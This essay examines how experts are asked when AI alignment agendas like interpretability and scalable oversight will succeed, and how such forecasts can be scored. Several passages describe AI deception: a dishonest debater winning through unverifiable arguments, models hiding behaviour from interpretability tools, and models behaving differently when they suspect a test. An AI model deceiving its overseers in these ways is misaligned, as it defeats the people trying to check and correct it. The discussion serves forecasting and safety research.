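# Asking Experts When Alignment Research Will Succeed: Methods, Biases and Track Records

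## What it means to ask experts when an alignment problem will be solved

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people behind them intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Researchers divide the work into research agendas, each built around one approach to making AI systems safe. Funders and governments have to choose between agendas years before anyone can see which ones succeeded, so they often ask the people who know the work best for dates and probabilities. Forecasters call this expert elicitation. It is usually called structured elicitation when the organisers follow a fixed, documented procedure designed to reduce known biases.

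Interpretability, for example, is a research agenda that tries to explain what happens inside an AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. Developers mostly cannot say why a modern model works, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, and nobody writes the rules the model follows. If interpretability matured, a developer could look for deceptive reasoning directly instead of guessing from behaviour.

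Scalable oversight starts from a different worry, which is that judges may not be able to tell good work from bad. This matters because developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that a judge approves of. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which someone who doesn't understand the science cannot give useful feedback on without an AI's help. In debate, the best-known proposal, two AI models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Its proponents hope that honesty is the winning strategy.

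### How far the methods had come by late 2026

Alignment methods have so far worked better on existing models than many researchers once feared. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he finds current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* attributes the better results partly to training on huge amounts of human text, which gave models a grasp of human values that researchers had expected to instil by trial and error. Models also improved in small steps, so developers could learn from failures and try again.

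The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their aims. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to narrower problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding neural networks towards work that should affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may catch fewer problems. These changes don't mean that interpretability has failed, but "when will interpretability succeed?" now has at least two readings, and a researcher could reasonably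 give a near date for the narrower aims and no date for full understanding.

The record for scalable oversight is harder to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into them than he hoped. Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate and now runs research at the nonprofit Resolution, is much less comfortable. He said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale, and that models that argued back and forth lost accuracy after a few turns, whereas human debaters can go on for hours.

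Irving also described a problem that has gone unsolved for years. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problem. She fixed one flaw in the rules after another until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the error in it. The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest one could then demand to be shown where. Irving knows of no good solution, and he expects any form of scalable oversight to be at risk from the same problem.

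AI systems now do some alignment research themselves, which makes its pace hard to predict. In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on alignment failures that a benchmark can score. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and tried again. Anthropic considers this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because the benchmark determines whether a fix worked, rather than a fallible human judge. Much alignment work can't be scored this way. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Human judgment is also systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, and they see minimal progress so far in training AI agents to do those tasks reliably.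 Automation may therefore greatly speed up the crisp parts of a research agenda while the fuzzy parts still delay its completion.

Researchers draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, told the podcaster Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it increasingly looks solvable. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, is less confident. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, was more pessimistic still. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, recorded in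 gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Much of this depends on whether good behaviour that people can check will generalise to situations where they can't. Irving traces his disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to blackboard sketches from 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving's doubts come partly from training models himself. DeepMind's Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after the team taught it poetry, it would write racist poems. Irving grants that stronger models than Sparrow probably generalise better, but he thinks the companies are relying on this too heavily.

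### Why the date matters

An alignment agenda is worth less if it succeeds only after the systems it was meant for have been built. Irving's most likely case is superintelligence within two to three years. Christiano gives it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a single year if developers do not slow down. When Resolution announced its launch in June 2026, it said it was unclear whether alignment would be ready on the same timeframe. If these estimates are even roughly right, an interpretability method that matures in 2040 could not inform a decision to train or release a superintelligent system in 2029. The method might have other uses, and it might still matter if governments slow the technology down, but a funder would value it considerably less than the same method in 2028.

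Dates also affect how to organise the work. Resolution describes its research areas as bets, all of which could fail, and gives a timing argument for housing them together. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get very few exchanges. The argument would be much weaker if superintelligence were thirty years away.

### The answer is a curve

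A full answer to the question of when an alignment agenda will succeed gives, for every future date, the probability that it will have succeeded by then. The single year that people tend to ask for leaves out most of what an expert believes, because the expert is unsure both when the agenda will succeed and whether it will succeed at all. If *T* is the time from now until the agenda meets a stated criterion of success, the full answer is the function *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*), which can only rise or stay flat. It need not reach 100%, since an approach may hit a dead end or its researchers may drop it. The difference between 100% and the level at which *F* eventually flattens out is the probability that the agenda never succeeds.

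A hypothetical expert on scalable oversight might give a 10% chance that the problem will be solved by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2035, 50% by the end of 2045, and a 65% chance that it will ever be solved. Plotted over time, the probability starts near zero, rises by a little over four percentage points a year between 2028 and 2035, then flattens as it approaches 65%. The remaining 35% is the chance that the problem is never solved.

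Several things follow that a single year would have concealed:

- The expert's median date is 2045, when the curve crosses 50%. But an interviewer who asks "supposing it does succeed, when?" should hear a much earlier date. Half of 65% is 32.5%, and if the curve rises steadily between 2028 and 2035 it gets there in early 2034. That is eleven years' difference with no change of opinion.
- An expert whose curve levels off below 50% has no median date at all. Organisers who insist on one will get a made-up number or a blank.
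- Waiting is evidence. If 2035 ends without success, 40 of the 100 points are gone, and the chance of eventual success falls from 65% to 25 out of 60, or about 42%. An expert who objects to that figure has probably drawn the wrong curve.

The ranking of two agendas can also depend on the deadline. Suppose the same expert gives a rival agenda a 20% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 but only a 25% chance of ever succeeding. A funder who asked which agenda is more likely to work eventually would clearly favor the first, but the rival is twice as likely to be ready if the systems in question arrive at the end of 2028.

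### Why one forecast can seldom be proved wrong

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose an expert gives scalable oversight a 10% chance of meeting its criterion by 2028. If it meets the criterion in 2027, the expert was not necessarily mistaken, because things with a 10% chance do happen. If 2028 passes without success, the forecast looks fine, but so would 2% or 30%.

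A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another, but usually only modestly. If one expert gives a 10% chance of success by 2028 and a colleague gives 50%, success by then favours the colleague by five to one (50% against 10%). No success favours the first expert by less than two to one (90% against 50%).

For this reason forecasters judge people on many forecasts and look for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated expert gives 10%, about one in ten comes true. Twenty such forecasts already make a fair test. About two should come true, and if eight do, the expert is either badly calibrated or very unlucky, since the chance of eight or more is roughly 1 in 2,400. (Calibration alone is a low bar. Someone who knows that a tenth of all projects succeed, and answers 10% every time, is perfectly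 calibrated and no help in choosing between them.)

The sum assumes that the twenty events are independent, but progress on different alignment agendas is linked. A jump in automated research could advance nearly all of them together, and a change in how companies build models could make several irrelevant in the same year. Twenty forecasts about alignment may therefore provide only a few independent tests, most of which will resolve too late to help anyone decide whom to believe now.

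Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests. Two people could interpret the same results differently in 2035 and disagree about whether the forecast event had occurred.

### What structure adds to a poll

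Because individual forecasts are so hard to check afterwards, the questions need to be worded carefully beforehand. The remarks by Pope, Leike, Christiano and Yudkowsky are typical of what an informal poll collects. They answer different questions, so they don't belong on a single scale of optimism. Christiano gives odds for single approaches to controlling superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the answer themselves. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can manage. Hubinger would presumably sound optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether the question concerned today's models or later ones. Averaging such answers would produce a number with no clear meaning.

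In a structured study, every expert answers the same written question, with the same criterion of success. The organisers choose the panel by a stated rule, so that readers can see whose views are missing. They ask for ranges as well as central guesses, and keep the experts' reasons along with the numbers. They also record the date, because estimates can change sharply. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. This structure removes some avoidable sources of error and leaves a record that other people can criticise, but it cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack.

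The method is older than the field of AI alignment. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to estimate how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Because no data existed, they questioned a handful of specialists repeatedly, passing information between them without letting them meet. They named the procedure Delphi, after the Greek oracle. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon used it on a much larger scale to predict when advances in science and technology would occur. Those forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

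Later researchers worked on weaknesses that repeated questioning alone does not fix. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people, including experts, give ranges that are too narrow. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. In the 2010s, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran tournaments that scored thousands of volunteers on their forecasts of world events. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues began a series of large surveys of AI researchers on when machines would match human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has since had AI specialists and practised forecasters debate their estimates, and in 2025 it started a standing panel that regularly answers new questions about AI.

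The organisers of a study of an alignment agenda first define what would count as success and under what conditions, such as how much funding the agenda receives. They recruit a panel that includes people who doubt the agenda as well as people who work on it, and they word the question about time carefully, because wording alone can change the answers. Each expert gives a range of dates and a probability that the agenda will never succeed, sees the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise. The experts also answer test questions, which the organisers use to judge how far to trust their ranges. The organisers then combine the individual forecasts into one and compare it with how similar forecasts turned out in other fields and with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

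## What alignment and AI researchers have been asked so far, and what they answered

Since 2022, researchers have answered questions about alignment such as whether the field is on track, how hard the problem is and which research deserves money. A few of those questions include a year. No published survey seems to have given a panel a written criterion of success for interpretability, scalable oversight or alignment as a whole, and then asked for a range of dates and the probability that the criterion is never met.

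The most direct attempt to estimate when alignment will be solved was at a meeting in London in the summer of 2022, where fourteen people discussed the future of AI safety. They first drew on a whiteboard when each of them expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive work). They then tried to do the same for solving alignment, and found that very few of them had thought it through. The few timelines they gave ended at 2037, fifteen years away.

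The organisers later used 2037 as the median in an illustrative calculation, but it is weak evidence about alignment, since it came from a handful of people with no agreed meaning of "solved". The blank answers are more useful, because they show that people who cared enough about AI safety to meet about it had dates for AGI but mostly none for alignment. Experts who are asked the question without warning may therefore make up a number on the spot.

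### Whether the field is on track before AGI

The largest survey of alignment researchers asked about timing only indirectly. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe the answers of about 125 people. Their employer, AE Studio, also does alignment research. They recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on the online forum LessWrong, and donated $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated each statement twice on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", once for their own view and once as a guess at what the alignment community believes.

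Most respondents did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Most also doubted that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches.

Respondents to the "on track before AGI" item had to compare two dates but didn't give either one. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 and an alignment solution in 2033 would disagree with the statement, and so would someone who expected AGI in 2060 and no solution ever. A funder would want to treat these two views very differently, because in the first case delaying AGI by three years, or spending enough to finish the research three years sooner, would fix the problem. On another item, most respondents did not expect AGI within five years (before about spring 2029), but this doesn't show when they thought the research would be finished.

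Respondents were more hopeful when the statement was about making significant progress before AGI, which is compatible with doubting that anyone will finish in time. They were also more hopeful than they had predicted each other to be. And they wrongly guessed that their colleagues expected AGI within five years. So anyone who had gauged the mood of the field in 2024 by asking insiders what "people in the field" thought would have come away with too gloomy a picture on both counts. (Their guesses about which research directions colleagues found promising were much better. Evaluations and interpretability came top, and theoretical work came last.)

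In October 2024, the forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, was a 1% chance that the control problem would be solved before the creation of "weak" AGI, a lower bar than full AGI. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains that the control problem includes alignment but also other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do. The low forecast is therefore not a result of counting only alignment as a solution.

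At the time, Metaculus users expected the first weakly general AI in April 2028, so their 1% is roughly a forecast for a deadline that might fall a few years before or after 2028. The other 99% combines "later" and "never".

### What will be possible by 2028

One question in the AI Impacts surveys comes much closer to a point on the curve. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

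The answers leaned towards no:

- 26% of respondents chose "very unlikely", meaning below 10%.
- 35% chose "unlikely", meaning 10–40%.
- 20% chose even odds.
- 15% chose "likely", meaning 60–90%.
- 5% chose "very likely", meaning above 90%.

Taking the midpoint of the band each respondent chose gives an average probability of about 36%. This estimate is rough, but it is tied to a year, and the on-track statements include no such probability.

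The answers still aren't a forecast of when interpretability will succeed, because the question covers only the systems of one year, and systems can lose a property they once had. Lindsey observed that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is one way this could happen. A researcher might expect developers to get true explanations in 2027 and lose them in 2028. Grace and colleagues also gave no test for telling a true explanation from a merely plausible one, and much interpretability research is an attempt to find one.

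The same survey asked how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance, compared with "unlikely" for typical systems in 2028. The difference is not a clean forecast of progress in interpretability, because the 2043 condition is easier to satisfy. Part of the rise would be there even if respondents expected no progress between the two dates.

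The forecast here is 36% and the one on Metaculus is 1%, though both concern the late 2020s. Different groups answered in different years, but much of the gap presumably exists because they were asked about different events. An AI that explains its choices correctly would be a considerable achievement, but it could still choose to do something terrible.

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) began asking forum readers how far they agreed with contested statements, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026). Their second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, followed on 30 July and included the statement "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". (Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out a model's internal computations.) The item is nearly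 a dated forecast, because the instructions told voters to read claims about the future as covering roughly the next two years, to about 2028, and to treat their percentage agreement as the probability they gave the statement.

According to CaML's summary of the results, *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of forum readers' votes were on the "agree" side. That is a share of voters, not a probability. If every voter had thought the statement 55% likely, 100% would have been on the "agree" side.

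The organisers had also put the statement privately to a panel of 14 researchers, who were more evenly split. They averaged +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, which would correspond to about 54% if they too were giving probabilities, but their answers varied widely. One panellist thought AIs would manage to hide things only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AIs a lot of influence over training, for example by having one model train its successor. Another expected an arms race. The first panellist's forecast was conditional, and the poll had no way to record the condition.

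The polls have other weaknesses, some of which CaML acknowledges. A vote in the middle of the scale could mean an informed estimate of 50% or no idea. Many of the panellists specialise in animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering, so their votes may not match the views of people who build interpretability tools. One forum reader objected that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how he read the terms. He suggested making the questions precise enough for Metaculus, but admitted that fewer people would then take part.

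The second round also included a statement that a narrower field, research on preventing AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, was making good progress and was on track. Only 3 of 73 forum voters agreed. Some commenters complained that the field had no clear feedback loops and that "good progress" could mean several things. Respondents to the AE Studio survey had similarly worried that alignment research in general lacked objective measures of impact. Researchers may well be right that a field is behind even if they have no timetable for it, but it is hard to turn such a judgment into a date.

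### What ten million dollars would achieve in two years

When a research result arrives depends on how much money and effort goes into it, but only one of these surveys included funding in its question. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues ran that survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. The survey divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, and respondents rated only the areas they knew.

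For each area, respondents said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements. The statement on importance was that resolving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages into a score for promise, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

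| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
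| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order at the top depends on very few people. If one of the three who rated the importance of the first area had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its promise would have dropped to about 18.4 and it would have fallen out of the top five. The result for oversight of agents is somewhat firmer because it rests on nine raters. O'Brien and colleagues advise reading the results as directional, and they left out areas with two or fewer ratings on either scale.

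The most relevant finding for the timing of interpretability is that eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some were in security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain. The others were about understanding models in depth, including mechanistic reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer). O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. By contrast, they list scalable oversight tools among the work funders could usefully support within two years for less than $10 million.

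This result and the AE Studio survey can both be right, even though interpretability was one of the two favourites in that survey. A researcher can find a direction exciting and still doubt that an extra $10 million will advance it much by early 2027. If the raters expected no significant advance by then with that much extra spending, they almost certainly didn't expect it to bring full success.

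The tractability statement has a deadline and a budget, but the event it predicts is only an advance, and agreeing that it will happen doesn't give it a probability. The deadline is only months away, and nobody could score the answers fairly without first establishing which areas received the money and what "measurable" meant in each. O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress, and a future study could base its success criteria on their suggestions.

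### How hard the problem is, and how many researchers know it

General AI researchers tend to regard alignment as a difficult problem. Grace and colleagues described a worry of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable AI could follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. They then asked respondents to rate the difficulty of this problem against other problems in AI. Of those who answered in 2023, 36% said "harder" and 21% said "much harder". A majority also considered the problem very important or among the most important in the field, though respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

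However, a rating of "harder than other problems in AI" is a poor guide to dates, because it depends on what the other problems are. In the same survey, researchers gave 33 of 39 AI tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, so a harder problem could take twelve years or a hundred.

Many of the researchers in such samples may also know little about the agendas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 who were emailed. Most were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Of the respondents, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it, and 33% were equally unfamiliar with "the AI alignment problem". Some of that 33% were accomplished machine learning researchers. If organisers asked a panel like this when scalable oversight would succeed, more than half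 the answers would come from people who had at most heard of it before.

Field also found that opinions clustered into two broad outlooks. One group tended to see future AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always just turn badly behaved AIs off. Someone with that view, if asked when alignment will be solved, might say that it already is or that there was never much of a problem, and either answer would distort an average of dates.

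Field's survey asked when people *should* build AGI, with options ranging from "never" to as fast as possible.

### Dates for almost everything else

Researchers do answer questions about dates when asked. For each of 39 tasks, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from around 250 people, estimating when the task would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, should it choose to. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years and half gave years for set probabilities, which affected the answers. The tasks included folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and installing the wiring in a house. The closest to alignment was explaining an AI's actions in games. The organisers could have used the same format to ask about interpretability or oversight.

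The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) have the same gap, because the standard list of questions had none about when safety research would succeed. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them for a 60% or 90% confidence interval for the date of the first human-level AI, and which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations, and governance.

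The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is probably the best-equipped group to ask. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the project aims to track what experts and the public believe about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. Each month the panel receives a new set of questions, called a wave, and its members can explain their forecasts in writing. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Sixty superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

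LEAP's organisers already ask separately whether something will happen and when. In Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026, they gave panellists a written definition of AGI and asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that it existed. They then asked for the year, assuming it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers give most of a cumulative probability curve, including the level at which it flattens out. The institute also repeats some questions so it can see whether people change their minds.

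Wave 9, run in May and June 2026, was an obvious place to ask about alignment because it covered the risks of AI. Instead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic decline and government restrictions on new models. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. That forecast doesn't measure experts' views of alignment research. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes, and a criminal could carry out a cyberattack with a perfectly obedient model.

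Other waves asked for dates on a wide range of subjects. In late 2025, panellists forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Wave 5, published in February 2026, included the question of when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting (discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). Further waves covered robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, was about benefits such as longer lives and economic growth (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

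The highlights from Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 include no forecasts of when an alignment problem will be solved. They omit some questions, so the full lists may include a minor one on this. Anyone with a well-defined alignment question could suggest it through the institute's public form.

Writing that question is probably the main obstacle. Nobody publishes an official figure for whether interpretability has succeeded, whereas a company's valuation is easy to look up. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, marks some of its entries as forecasting questions in form but perhaps impossible to resolve. It suggests paying an experienced forecasting group such as Samotsvety to estimate them anyway, and proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgment to decide outcomes that no other source could settle.

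## Deciding what counts as solved, and under what conditions

Every forecasting question needs a resolution criterion, a rule for deciding whether and when the event has happened. Writing one for an alignment agenda is hard because researchers on the same agenda disagree about what would count as finishing it.

Amodei describes Anthropic's goal for interpretability as something like a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, also aims at full understanding but notes that nobody has a watertight definition of it. One reader replied that the goal is unattainable because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and because answering even one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns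 the answer. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposes a much less demanding standard, based on empirical tests that researchers believe are decent proxies for what they ultimately care about.

"Solving alignment" is no clearer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it and solving it forever. The definition in his earlier notes under the same title begins by requiring that people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover and have built the dangerous kind of superintelligence. That definition is sensible for a philosopher, but a funder can't use it to ask whether alignment will be solved before superintelligence arrives, because it doesn't count alignment as solved until superintelligence has been built.

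### A test, adoption or a verdict

The most obvious criterion is a test with a pass mark. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests two kinds. In the first, researchers write an explanation of when an internal feature of a model switches on, replace the feature's real activity with the explanation's predictions, and check that the model performs as well as before. In the second, they isolate the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and check that it is both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour. Every existing method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones and expect to replace them as they find flaws. Changing tests in this way is healthy for a research field, but a forecasting question has to keep the same test for decades.

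Scalable oversight has a convenient measure called performance gap recovered. If judges get 60% of answers right alone, the best achievable score is 90%, and an oversight method brings them to 81%, the method has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%. This measure is why Leike counts oversight among the areas where progress is measurable. But he says in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite aiming much of its oversight research at them.

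A second kind of criterion is adoption, which outsiders can often check from what companies publish. Adoption shows that somebody finds a method useful, which a high test score doesn't. However, companies adopt methods long before anyone would call them finished. Anthropic has used interpretability methods, which look inside a model, to estimate how much of its models' good behavior depends on their suspecting a test. So the question "Will a leading developer use interpretability to assess its models?" would have resolved yes by January 2026, even though the interpretability agenda was nowhere near complete. A company could also reject a working method because it costs too much.

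The third option is to let people decide later. When OpenAI set out to solve the alignment of superintelligence in 2023, Leike and Sutskever wrote that solving it included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. Apart Research's *Safety timelines*, written after the 2022 London meeting, would leave the decision to fifteen recognised experts. Each would consider a proposed solution and give the probability that very powerful AI built with it would increase human flourishing, assuming that nobody used the AI maliciously and that it came out within five years. The solution would count if their average exceeded 75%, 85% or 95%.

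The choice between those thresholds greatly affects how much disagreement could block a solution. At 75%, a solution would pass even if three experts were certain it would fail, as long as the other twelve were certain it would succeed, because the average would be 80%. At 95%, a single expert who gave less than 25% could block it even if the other fourteen were certain it would succeed. Organisers would also have to say who picks the fifteen, perhaps ten years before the experts are needed.

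A later panel can at least judge the question that matters, using evidence nobody foresaw, but it can also be wrong. Metaculus' *Self-resolving question methods*, a proposal for questions that settle when forecasters converge, warns that the convergence may merely be self-reinforcing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without supporting evidence. They also expect AI-written alignment research to be harder to check than human work, because training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. A panel could therefore declare success because the research had become more persuasive.

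### Repairing a vague question

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use the term "proto-question" for a question whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle objectively. Their AI agents wrote 14,073 proto-questions, added precise criteria, and kept only 1,499 after checking for quality, ambiguity and duplicates. Although these questions only had to last about three months, the researchers estimate that about 4% had to be annulled, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. In a sample of 100 that an expert checked by hand, three needed annulling, two of them because the named source never published the required data.

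"When will interpretability be solved?" is a proto-question. A repaired version might be:

> In what year, if ever, will a team first pass this test? An outside laboratory takes 40 copies of a model released in the previous 12 months by one of five named developers. It trains a different hidden aim into each of 20 copies and leaves the rest unaltered. The team may examine the models' internals but not their training data. To pass, it must identify at least 18 of the hidden aims and raise no more than two false alarms on the unaltered copies. The pass counts only if a second team that sees only the models' outputs identifies no more than 12 of the aims. If nobody runs the test for three years, three named referees decide whether any published method would have passed.

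The laboratory knows the right answers because it planted the aims. *Martian Interpretability Challenge* calls for such tests against a known truth, since researchers otherwise tend to compare methods only with each other or accept results that look right. The second team is included to test whether looking inside the model added something. But if outputs alone ever revealed 15 of the 20 aims, the question could not resolve yes, however good interpretability became. Planted aims may also be easier to find than ones that arose by accident in training.

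For scalable oversight, the vague question might be "When will people be able to supervise AI that is smarter than they are?" and the repaired one:

> In what year, if ever, will two independent groups first report that non-expert judges, using the same published oversight method, closed at least 80% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and experts' accuracy? Each group must use at least 500 questions from five named fields, with answers that the organisers know and the judges cannot look up. The organisers must train the AI advisers to persuade the judges, whether or not the advice is correct.

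If judges scored 55% alone and experts 95%, the method would have to bring the judges to 87%. The rule about advisers is needed because a method that works only with honest AI would fail if an AI used the long, confusing arguments that made Barnes's debate rules fail. But the test uses questions with known answers, and people want oversight mainly when the answers are unknown.

Both revised questions are easier to score than the originals but further from what a funder wants to know. A study can narrow that gap by adding a linking question: if a method passes, how likely is a later panel to judge it reliable enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research? An expert who gives a 60% chance of a pass by 2032, and a 25% chance of the panel's approval if the method passes, is giving a 15% chance that both will happen. If the study had asked only the first question, a funder might have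 taken 60% as the chance of getting a method reliable enough for that work.

### What happened when LEAP asked about a later panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel shows how easily forecasts of a future verdict can be misread. The first wave of its survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

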